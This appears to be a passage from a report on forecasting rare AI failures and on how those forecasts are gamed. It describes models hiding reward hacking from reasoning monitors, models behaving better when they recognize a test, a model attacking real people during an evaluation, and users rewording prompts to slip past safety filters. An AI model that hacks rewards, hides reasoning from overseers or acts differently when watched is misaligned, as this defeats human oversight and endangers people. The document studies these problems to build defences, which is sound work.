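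Stepwise sampling reaches rare events without extrapolating beyond the data. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to find prompts that make models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, generates variations on them and repeats. Suppose each round keeps the top tenth, and after three rounds 30% of the prompts reach the target length. The probability that a random starting prompt reaches it is then $0.1^3\times0.3$, or 0.03%. The method needed as few as 200 responses, but it can miss a rare type of failure if no milder cases lead towards it. The prompts were strings of tokens built from random numbers, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as failure rates in real use.

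## Checking whether a forecast can be gamed

The errors described so far can occur even if nobody wants a particular result. But a developer may want a low forecast so that it can release a model, and a user may want a low score so that the model will answer. A forecast can also be wrong because the model behaves better in tests than in real use, whether or not it has anything like a motive for doing so.

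### Easy inputs and lenient graders

A developer can deliberately make most of the mistakes that inflate results by accident. One of the simplest is adding easy inputs to the test. Suppose a forecaster has an AUROC of 0.70, meaning it ranks a random failing input above a random safe one 70% of the time. The developer then doubles the number of safe inputs by adding greetings and other trivial messages, all of which score lower than every failing input. The AUROC rises to $(0.70+1.00)/2=0.85$, although the forecaster hasn't improved.

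A developer can lower the forecast failure rate by leaving out difficult inputs. Suppose long coding tasks make up 2% of traffic and fail 5% of the time, while everything else fails 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 0.2%, but leaving out the coding tasks lowers it to 0.1%. Some exclusions have a good reason. For example, Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files because their software could not process them. A forecast with exclusions covers only the remaining traffic. The developer should list the exclusions before seeing any failure rates.

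The developer can also choose what counts as a failure. Raising Angell and colleagues' cutoff for a harmful answer from 0.75 to 0.9 could only reduce the number of failures counted, and the model's responses would stay the same.

A lenient grader is harder to notice because the forecast can still look accurate. Suppose a model fails 100 times in 100,000 responses, both in the test and after release. If the same grader checks both sets, catching 30% of failures and raising no false alarms, the forecast and the observed count will both be 30. Exposing the mistake requires someone outside the developer's team to mix known failures into the responses and count how many the grader catches.

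### Training a model to match its forecast

Developers can also change the model to fit the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum did this openly, as a way to make rare failures easier to predict. They began with the straight-line method of Jones and colleagues. Their "forecastability loss" measures how far a line fitted to a small test is from the highest scores in a much larger set of inputs:

$$L=\sum_j w_j\,(\hat Q_j-Y_j)^2.$$

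Here $Y_j$ is the $j$-th highest score in the larger set, $\hat Q_j$ is the line's forecast of it, and $w_j$ is a weight. Both the scores and the line depend on the model, so training can reduce the loss by changing either.

Training can reduce the loss by making the model safer on the worst input if the line underestimates that input's risk, or more dangerous on it if the line overestimates the risk. The line usually overestimates, and the plain version of the training often made models predictable by increasing many of their risks.

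Schwarzer and Niekum's secret password example had no protection against gaming. Training made the forecast for the worst prompt almost perfect, raising it from 35% to about 98%, but it also made the model slightly less safe, raising the actual chance of a leak from 93% to about 98%.

For their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked each input from contributing to any update that would raise that input's own risk. They tested this version on a password game and a gridworld. In the password game, they trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on some passwords and tested it on others. The gridworld was an 8-by-8 grid in which a program had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. In both, a dangerous kind of input was so rare that a small test would usually miss it. For example, about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps.

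The table compares the results with those of the original model. Direct training means ordinary training to reduce failures on the same inputs. The last column shows results for the unchanged model with a learned correction applied to the forecast.

| | Forecastability training | Direct training | Corrected forecast only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password game, squared forecast error | about 60 times smaller | less than 20 times smaller | less than 20 times smaller |
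| Password game, worst chance of a leak | about 40 orders of magnitude lower | about the same | unchanged |
| Gridworld, squared forecast error | 14 times smaller | 15 times smaller | 6 times smaller |
| Gridworld, worst-case loss of reward | 3.5 times smaller | 2.6 times smaller | unchanged |

The errors are squared, so a 60-fold reduction means the error itself shrank about eightfold. In the gridworld, forecastability training did better than direct training only after both also received the learned correction (52-fold versus 26-fold reductions). In the password game, forecastability training also changed the model's behavior in ordinary conversations far less than direct training did.

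Training on the forecast can make a model safer or make it predictably dangerous, and the forecast error looks equally good either way. A developer who trains like this should publish the failure rates from before and after the training along with the forecast error. That comparison should cover kinds of failure that the training left out. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords, but they built the test prompts the same way as the training prompts, so the experiment does not show whether the forecasts would be accurate for a new kind of trick.

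### Training away the evidence

Training can also remove the evidence that a grader relies on. While preparing Gemini 4 Argon, Google found that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning in a small training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. No released model came out of that run.

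In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence comes from only two runs.

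For a rough estimate, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the 26% increase applies to their number, which makes 126 at the end. The model would mention 89 of the first 100 in its reasoning and 80 of the later 126. A grader that relied on the reasoning would therefore count about 10% fewer hacks, although the actual number had risen by 26%. A forecaster trained on that grader's labels would learn to give low scores to the inputs on which the model hacks without mentioning it.

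Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can run a second grader that checks only the model's actions, such as whether it deleted a failing test. If the gap between the two graders' counts grows during training, the reasoning is becoming less informative.

Reasoning may become less informative even without such a penalty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

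### When the model recognizes a test

If a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, the labels from that test will understate the risk in real use. Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable OpenAI's tests were. They showed complete records of GPT-5.2's sessions to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used automated monitors to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test.

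| | Traditional alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy called the session a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning said this was an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning discussed the oversight process | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The range in the top row also covers coding and mathematics tests. The clues were usually obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the copy misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

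In simulated deployments, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. The copy therefore labeled at most about 14% of the simulated sessions as tests. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and the change in style might let it detect the simulation.

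AISI has also found high rates of suspicion. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure isn't comparable with the 98.9–100% for OpenAI's tests, because considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still suspect it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions.

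### Recognizing a test and acting on it

Recognition distorts a forecast only if the model also acts differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behavior that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is in a test. If a model takes a share $a$ of inputs for tests, fails at rate $r_T$ on those and at rate $r_R$ on the rest, its overall failure rate is

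$$a\,r_T+(1-a)\,r_R.$$

Suppose the model fails on 1% of the inputs it classifies as tests and 4% of the others. A traditional test in which it classifies 99% of the inputs as tests gives a failure rate of 1.03%. In real use, where it classifies 5.4% of inputs as tests, the rate is 3.84%, almost four times as high. A simulation in which it classifies 14% of inputs as tests gives 3.58%, which is close to the real rate. But if the model fails on 4% of inputs however it classifies them, all three rates are 4%, and its ability to detect tests doesn't distort the results.

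There is some evidence that models act differently when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it. Anthropic examined models' internal activity during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

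The effect can also go the other way. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the situation was a test therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

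Good behavior in a test is harder to interpret than bad behavior. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

How much a model's ability to recognize test prompts harms a per-input forecaster depends on how recognition varies between inputs. If the model recognizes every test prompt and its odds of failing fall by the same factor on each, the ranking of inputs stays the same and only the probabilities need correcting. If it recognizes only some of them, the forecaster may learn which prompts look like tests. It could then give a low score to a dangerous request from a real user because the request looks like a test.

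To check whether a model behaves differently when it sees signs of a test, a developer can present the same request twice, once in the usual test format and once as part of an ordinary working session, and compare the failure rates. Rewording alone can change a request's risk enormously, so the developer needs many such pairs, plus a control group of rewordings that leave the signs of a test in place. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is a poor check, because the prompts that give the test away may differ in other ways too.

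Evaluators with access to a model's activations can also try to suppress its awareness of the test directly, without changing the prompt. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access, because governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims without it.

### When users respond to the score

When a forecaster's score decides whether users get an answer, they have a reason to change their inputs. Some people work hard to get past safeguards, but ordinary customers who rephrase a question until they get an answer can have a similar effect on the forecaster.

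Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this kind of problem as a game with two moves. The operator chooses a rule for accepting inputs. A user with input $x$ then submits whichever version $y$ maximizes

$$v\,A(y)-c(x,y),$$

where $A(y)$ is 1 if the rule accepts $y$ and 0 otherwise, $v$ is what acceptance is worth to the user, and $c(x,y)$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $y$. The operator should choose the rule that works best after users have responded, which may differ from the rule that works best on the original inputs.

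Suppose a forecaster scores 1,000 requests from 0 to 100, and the operator blocks every request that scores 50 or more.

| Original score | Requests | Requests on which the model would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 800 | 2 |
| 30–49 | 100 | 3 |
| 50–69 | 60 | 15 |
| 70–100 | 40 | 30 |

At first the operator blocks 100 requests, including 45 of the 50 that would fail. Then users learn to lower their scores by rewording. Each point takes half a minute, and an answer is worth ten minutes of a user's time, so users will lower a score by up to 20 points. The 60 requests in the 50–69 group now get through, and the operator blocks only 40, of which 30 would fail. If rewording doesn't change whether the model fails, recall falls from 90% to 60% while precision rises from 45% to 75%, so an operator who watched only precision would think the forecaster had improved.

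If the operator expects this and lowers the threshold to 30, the rule again stops exactly the 100 requests it was meant to stop. Users in the 30–49 group can still get through by rewording their requests, but those who started at 50 or above can't get below 30. The 97 users in the 30–49 group whose requests were harmless have to spend time rewording them, and the operator will refuse any who don't know how.

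Rewording a request to a language model can also change the real risk. If a user replaces an ambiguous request with a clear one and the failure probability falls along with the score, the forecaster has worked as intended. The forecast has been gamed only when the score falls but the risk does not. The operator can look for this among the requests just below the threshold. In the example, the 30–49 group would grow from 100 requests to 160 after users responded, and its failure rate would rise from 3% to 11%. To measure that rate, the operator has to keep grading a random sample of the answers to requests that pass.

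Users have no incentive to game forecasts made before release, because those forecasts don't affect the answers they get. A forecaster that worked well in testing may therefore start to fail soon after the operator begins using it to block requests. The operator should test it again once users have had time to react.

### Safeguards against gaming

Sealed test inputs protect against several of these problems. Someone outside the team that trains the model chooses the inputs and keeps them secret until the forecasts are final. Google described a version of this for its first Gemini models in a paper reposted by HackerNoon. The company kept the data for its final safety evaluations out of training and gave the developers only general findings, while outside groups designed their own tests.

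Even a sealed set of inputs can produce a misleading forecast if the developer sees the results too often. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate models on the same 10,000 sealed inputs and releases the one with the fewest failures. If every candidate's true failure rate is one in 1,000 responses, each should fail about ten times, but the best of the 20 will typically fail only four or five times. The forecast would then be about half the true rate, even though nobody trained on the inputs. The developer should choose the model first, test it once on the sealed inputs, and use new inputs for the next release.

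The developer should also register the forecast before anyone sees the outcome, as OpenAI did with its GPT-5.4 forecasts. The record needs to include the model version, the rule for choosing inputs, the exclusions, the grading instructions, the definition of a failure and the score for each input. A developer that can't publish its inputs can publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. If the developer has to change the method before the results arrive, it should keep the original forecast and report how both versions did.

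Graders should not work for the team whose forecast they are checking, and an automated grader should not be one that the developer used to train the model. Training against a grader's verdicts rewards the model for misbehavior that the grader misses. Developers should not train against the forecaster's scores either, especially a probe's scores, since training could change the activations that the probe reads without changing what the model does. Developers can use one set of inputs and graders to fix the failures they find and keep a separate set for the forecast, so that they test each fix on inputs they didn't use to make it.

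## Deciding what a forecast is good enough for

Even a forecast made honestly may not be accurate enough for its intended use. How accurate it has to be depends on what someone will do with it and how serious a mistake would be.

### What each use demands

A forecast only needs to rank inputs well to be useful for choosing which ones to test more deeply. The AIRBench forecaster was good enough for this, with lifts of about 2.5 and 1.9.

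Sending risky inputs to a person works only if the forecaster is reasonably precise while flagging no more inputs than the reviewers can handle. In the earlier example of a million inputs, the forecaster flagged 10,089. If those inputs arrived in one day and each took four minutes to review, the operator would need 84 full-time reviewers. A second model could screen the flagged inputs first. If it kept 95% of the real failures and 5% of the false alarms, about 585 inputs would remain. Five people could review them, and precision would rise from 0.9% to about 15%. The second model would have to achieve those error rates on the flagged inputs, which are probably harder to tell apart than ordinary ones.

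Approving a release requires a calibrated estimate of how often the model will fail across everything users send, including rare failures. The closer the estimate is to the company's limit, the more accurate it has to be. Suppose the limit for harassment is 100 per 100,000 responses. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5 and the real rate was 63.4, so the error wouldn't have changed the decision because both are below the limit. If the limit for calculator hacking were 10, the forecast of 1.7 would have led the company to approve a model whose real rate was 35.2.

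A model can be unsafe even if its inputs get low scores. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in ten million per input, but there is a 1% chance that the tests missed a type of failure that occurs once in 1,000 inputs. The overall probability is then at least $0.01 \times 0.001$, or one in 100,000, a hundred times the forecast. Low-scoring inputs can also cause many failures in total. In the example of a million inputs, ten unflagged inputs failed. At that rate, a service with 100 million similar requests a day would have about 1,000 such failures daily.

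### When to act

Let $p$ be an input's failure probability and $H$ the harm that a failure would do, in money or some other common unit. Suppose an action, such as a review, costs $C$ and prevents a share $e$ of the harm. The action is worth taking if the harm it prevents on average is greater than its cost:

$$p\,e\,H>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{eH}.$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even probability. If the action is to send the request to an older version of the model, $pe$ is how much the switch lowers the failure probability.

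The table applies this rule to the million inputs, assuming that every check prevents the failure ($e=1$). The last two columns show the harm prevented minus the cost of checking, which is zero if nothing is checked.

| Harm per failure | Cost per check | Break-even probability | Check flagged inputs | Check every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | 0.1% | +$7,991 | −$90,000 |
| $100 | $5 | 5% | −$41,445 | −$4,990,000 |
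| $10,000 | $0.10 | 0.001% | +$898,991 | +$900,000 |
| $10,000 | $5 | 0.05% | +$849,555 | −$4,000,000 |

With a harm of $100, the same forecaster saves money if another model does each check for ten cents, but loses money if a person does it for five dollars. With a harm of $10,000, it saves money at either price, though checking every input saves slightly more when checks cost ten cents.

The forecaster is useful only if the break-even probability lies between the failure rates of the flagged inputs (0.89%) and the unflagged ones (0.00101%). The operator should check no inputs if the break-even probability is above that range, and every input if it is below.

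Some harms are hard to price, but the same rule can show what price an operator's decision implies. An operator who won't spend $5 to check an input with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure is treating the failure as less than $50,000 of harm.

Meta changes its threshold as the stakes change. Abreu and colleagues describe blocking the riskiest 5% of code changes at weekends, when few engineers are available to fix an incident, and the riskiest 50% in periods of heavy use such as Black Friday. With the simple statistical model, these thresholds caught 18.7% and 84.6% of the changes that caused serious incidents. A threshold of 10% caught 27.9%, so raising it to 50% blocked another 40% of changes and caught another 56.7% of those that caused serious incidents. The extra changes caused incidents at only 1.4 times the average rate. Meta has to use that rate to decide whether blocking them is worthwhile,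 because the much riskier changes at the top raise the average for everything it blocks.

The threshold also affects how much a better model helps. A language model that Meta trained on code changes caught 40% more incidents than the simple model at the 5% threshold and 52% more at 10%, but only 5% more at 50%.

### When checking everything is cheapest

In Herbold's cost comparison, checking a defect-free file cost one unit, checking a defective file cost nothing, and missing a defect cost 15 units, the low end of a published range of 15 to 50. If $p$ is the chance that a file is defective, checking it costs less on average than skipping it when $15p>1-p$, or when $p$ is above 6.25%. Defects were much more common than that in both collections, so a predictor could save money only by identifying files that were much less likely than average to be defective.

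Most predictors did this badly. Flagging every file had an average cost of 0.53 units in one collection and 0.72 in the other. A logistic regression trained on all the other projects' data had average costs of 4.7 and 1.31. Even flagging files by coin toss did better than the regression in the first collection, with an average cost of 3.84.

Herbold made six comparisons, using three cost measures on each of the two collections. In five of them, no method did significantly better than flagging everything. In the sixth, a method trained with the same 15-to-1 cost ratio ranked higher than flagging everything, even though its average cost was also higher (0.82 against 0.72). This was possible because the ranking counted only how the methods placed on each project, not the size of the differences.

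Two of the three measures depended on how many defects a team finds for the amount of code it reads, so they required an order for reading the files. When every file had the same score, Herbold put the shortest first. A team reading in that order would find 32% to 34% of the defects in the first 20% of the code. Many of the best predictors had given nearly every file the same label, so their files were also ordered almost entirely from shortest to longest.

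These results depend on assumptions about cost. *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) notes that earlier cost models often assume that inspectors find every predicted defect and that each defect belongs to exactly one file. The paper drops both assumptions, and its simulations show that allowing for defects that span several files can change the estimated costs.

Standard accuracy measures can't replace a cost calculation. Tunkel and Herbold (2021), in *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential*, tried to predict a defect predictor's savings from its accuracy measures and found no stable relationship. Stradowski and Madeyski (2024), in *Costs and Benefits of Machine Learning Software Defect Prediction*, report the proposed explanation that a few very large files account for most of the cost.

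Estimated savings can also be misleading if they leave out the cost of missed defects, since skipping all testing would save the whole budget. Sharma and Sadam estimated that their cross-project predictor would save between 50% and 69% of the testing budget, depending on the data collection. They reported missed defects separately, so the cost of those defects still has to be subtracted from the savings.

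### Predictions that developers ignored

A prediction also has to lead someone to do something useful. In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (2013), Lewis, Lin and colleagues deployed a defect predictor across Google and found no identifiable change in developers' behavior.

Lewis and colleagues had asked developers what they wanted before building the tool. According to Peters (2013), who reviewed the study, they showed volunteers the results of existing methods, including one that ranked files by number of closed bugs. Developers wanted to know why a tool had flagged a file and what they should do about it. They also cared more about files that were causing problems now than about files that had been buggy in the past. The deployed tool was an improved version of the closed-bugs ranking. It favored current problems and showed why it had flagged a file, but it didn't suggest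 what to do. Lewis and colleagues thought this was why it failed.

The closed-bugs ranking may still have been accurate. One of the study's authors, quoted by Boyter (2015), said that it had done well when developers reviewed its results, and suggested using predictions in automated tools instead, for example to run the tests most likely to fail first. Similarly, a program that samples more responses to high-scoring prompts doesn't need an explanation of each score.

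*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Meta that covered the riskiest 5% of code changes over five weeks, 15,794 in all. About half were assigned at random to a new process that added an expert reviewer. If a change was still high-risk, developers could not submit it until they got approval, added a plan for reversing it safely or gave a reason for going ahead.

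Reviewers made 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The number of changes that ended with a risk score below the threshold rose by 9.6%, while processing time rose by only 0.45%. Because assignment was random, these differences are good evidence that the process changed people's behavior. But the trial didn't measure whether the process prevented incidents, and authors may have lowered a change's score without making the change safer. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score is not an observed reduction in risk.

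### Predicting test failures at Nokia

Nokia tried predicting which tests would fail, which takes less work than predicting defects in the code. Its software for 5G base stations has over 60 million lines of code, and some tests take hours or days on equipment that costs millions of euros. *Predicting test failures induced by software defects* (Madeyski and Stradowski, 2025) used almost 800,000 test results that the company already had. The method didn't require measuring the code or using SZZ to trace bugs back to it, because testers had already confirmed which failures came from software defects. The most useful features were the week of the test, the test itself and the part of the company that ran it.

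The researchers always trained on earlier months and tested on the next. These are the results for CatBoost, the decision-tree method they recommend, with its default settings:

| Test period, 2021 | Failed tests | Flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 567 | 417 | 76 | 18% | 13% |
| April | 595 | 568 | 127 | 22% | 21% |
| May | 477 | 132 | 93 | 70% | 19% |
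| First half of June | 2,847 | 49 | 47 | 96% | 2% |

Nokia's engineers cared most about precision because false alarms waste their time, and in June only two of the 49 flags were wrong. But the predictor missed 2,800 failures that month, so it would have been a terrible way to decide which tests to skip.

Stradowski and Madeyski had already estimated whether such a system would pay for itself, using figures that they altered to protect confidential data. In every two-week cycle, engineers would investigate ten tests that had been predicted to fail but passed. Each investigation would take 30 hours and cost €1,500. A defect that reached a customer would cost €8,000 on average, so an investigation would pay for itself if it had more than a 19% chance of finding one.

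A simple version of the system would cost €11,000 to set up and €100 per cycle to run. With ten investigations, the first cycle would cost €26,100. If five of them found a defect, the company would avoid €40,000 in costs, for a profit of €0.53 per euro spent. If nine did, the profit would be €1.76 per euro.

A more advanced version with 99% precision would cost €255,000 to set up and lose €0.71 per euro in the first cycle. Its total profit would overtake the simple version's after 34 cycles, but its return per euro would do so only after 151 cycles, or nearly six years. The company's choice would depend partly on whether it cared more about total profit or return per euro.

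These are projections, and the assumption that nine in ten investigations would succeed is doubtful. It came from an earlier experiment with ordinary cross-validation. Precision in the time-ordered tests was as low as 18%, though the ten most confident predictions would probably do better. The more serious problem is that precision measured how many of the predicted failures had failed in testing. The engineers would investigate only tests that were predicted to fail but had passed, and the precision figures counted all of those as false alarms. Neither 90% nor 18% therefore shows how many of these passed tests had missed a real defect. Nokia would have to investigate some of them to find out.

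False alarms also reduce trust in a predictor. In *Your AI is impressive, but my code does not have any bugs* (2025), Stradowski and Madeyski describe Nokia engineers resisting predictions that challenged their own work. When a predictor's precision was low, the team shared only a fixed number of its most confident predictions. The team gave skeptical engineers a shorter list with a higher confidence threshold, and the number of skeptics fell during the project. Stradowski and Madeyski argue that companies should judge a predictor by how many defects engineers fix because of it, but they don't report that number for Nokia.

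### How acting on forecasts distorts the data

Once people act on a predictor's scores, later data can make it look better or worse than it is. It looks better if people search harder for failures where it predicts them. Suppose a useless predictor flags half of a program's files, and each half contains 100 bugs. Inspectors find 80 bugs in the flagged half, while users report only 30 in the other half. The flagged files now seem 2.7 times as buggy, and a predictor retrained on these records will probably flag them again.

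The same thing can happen with prompts. If a tester draws 150 responses to each flagged prompt and five to each of the others, a prompt that fails on 1% of responses has a 78% chance of at least one recorded failure if flagged and a 5% chance if not. Comparing failures per response, instead of counting prompts that ever failed, corrects for the difference in sampling.

Records can be biased even when a company keeps them carefully. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) examined IBM's Jazz project, where automated tools helped programmers link bug reports to code changes. The paper still found biases in the data and concluded that they probably came from the way people develop software.

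Blocking risky inputs, by contrast, makes a good forecaster look useless. In the example of a million inputs, the forecaster flagged 90 of the 100 failing inputs. If the operator blocks everything it flags, only the other ten failures appear in the records. The forecaster's measured recall is then zero, although its true recall is 90%. If the developer labels the blocked inputs as safe and retrains, the new forecaster will learn to give low scores to the inputs that most need flagging.

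Repairs cause the same confusion. At Meta, the author of a blocked change can modify it or wait. If the modified change causes no incident, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the modification may have prevented an incident. A developer who retrains a model to fix its failures on flagged prompts should therefore judge the forecaster by how the model responded before retraining.

### Leaving a random sample outside the policy

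The operator can correct for blocking by treating a small random share of the flagged inputs as if they had no flag. If the share is $s$, each failure among them stands for $1/s$ failures among all the flagged inputs. With 5% exempt, about 504 of the 10,089 flagged inputs would go through and about 4.5 would fail, which gives an estimate of $4.5\times20=90$. The typical error would be 47%, falling to about 10% after 20 million inputs.

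The operator can correct for uneven inspection by checking a random sample of unflagged inputs as closely as the flagged ones. This takes time but doesn't expose anyone to extra harm.

Meta's trial had a similar comparison group, with 7,981 of the riskiest changes randomly assigned to the normal process. These changes still received ordinary code review, so they lacked only the new safeguard.

Exempting flagged inputs becomes unacceptable when failures do severe harm. Letting 4.5 failures through per million inputs costs $450 if each does $100 of harm and $45,000 if each does $10,000. If a failure could help someone build a biological weapon, no improvement in the data would justify letting it through.

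For such inputs, the operator can have the model write a response, then grade it without showing it to the user. This is a form of shadow mode, in which a company runs a new system without letting it affect anyone. It is fairly safe for text, but an agent can do damage before anyone grades its work, so the operator would have to simulate the agent's tools.

Shadow mode doesn't always show what would have happened. Prime Video blocks all software changes during major live events, and *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* proposes using a risk score to let the safer ones through. On past data, the score had a precision of 93% and a recall of 79%, so it would have cleared about a fifth of the risky changes. The company plans to test the score in shadow mode during live events. If the block stays in place during the test, the company will learn how many changes the score would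 clear, but not which of them would have disrupted an event. Hidden responses have a similar limitation. The user can't reply to them, so the operator won't see failures that would have developed later in the conversation.
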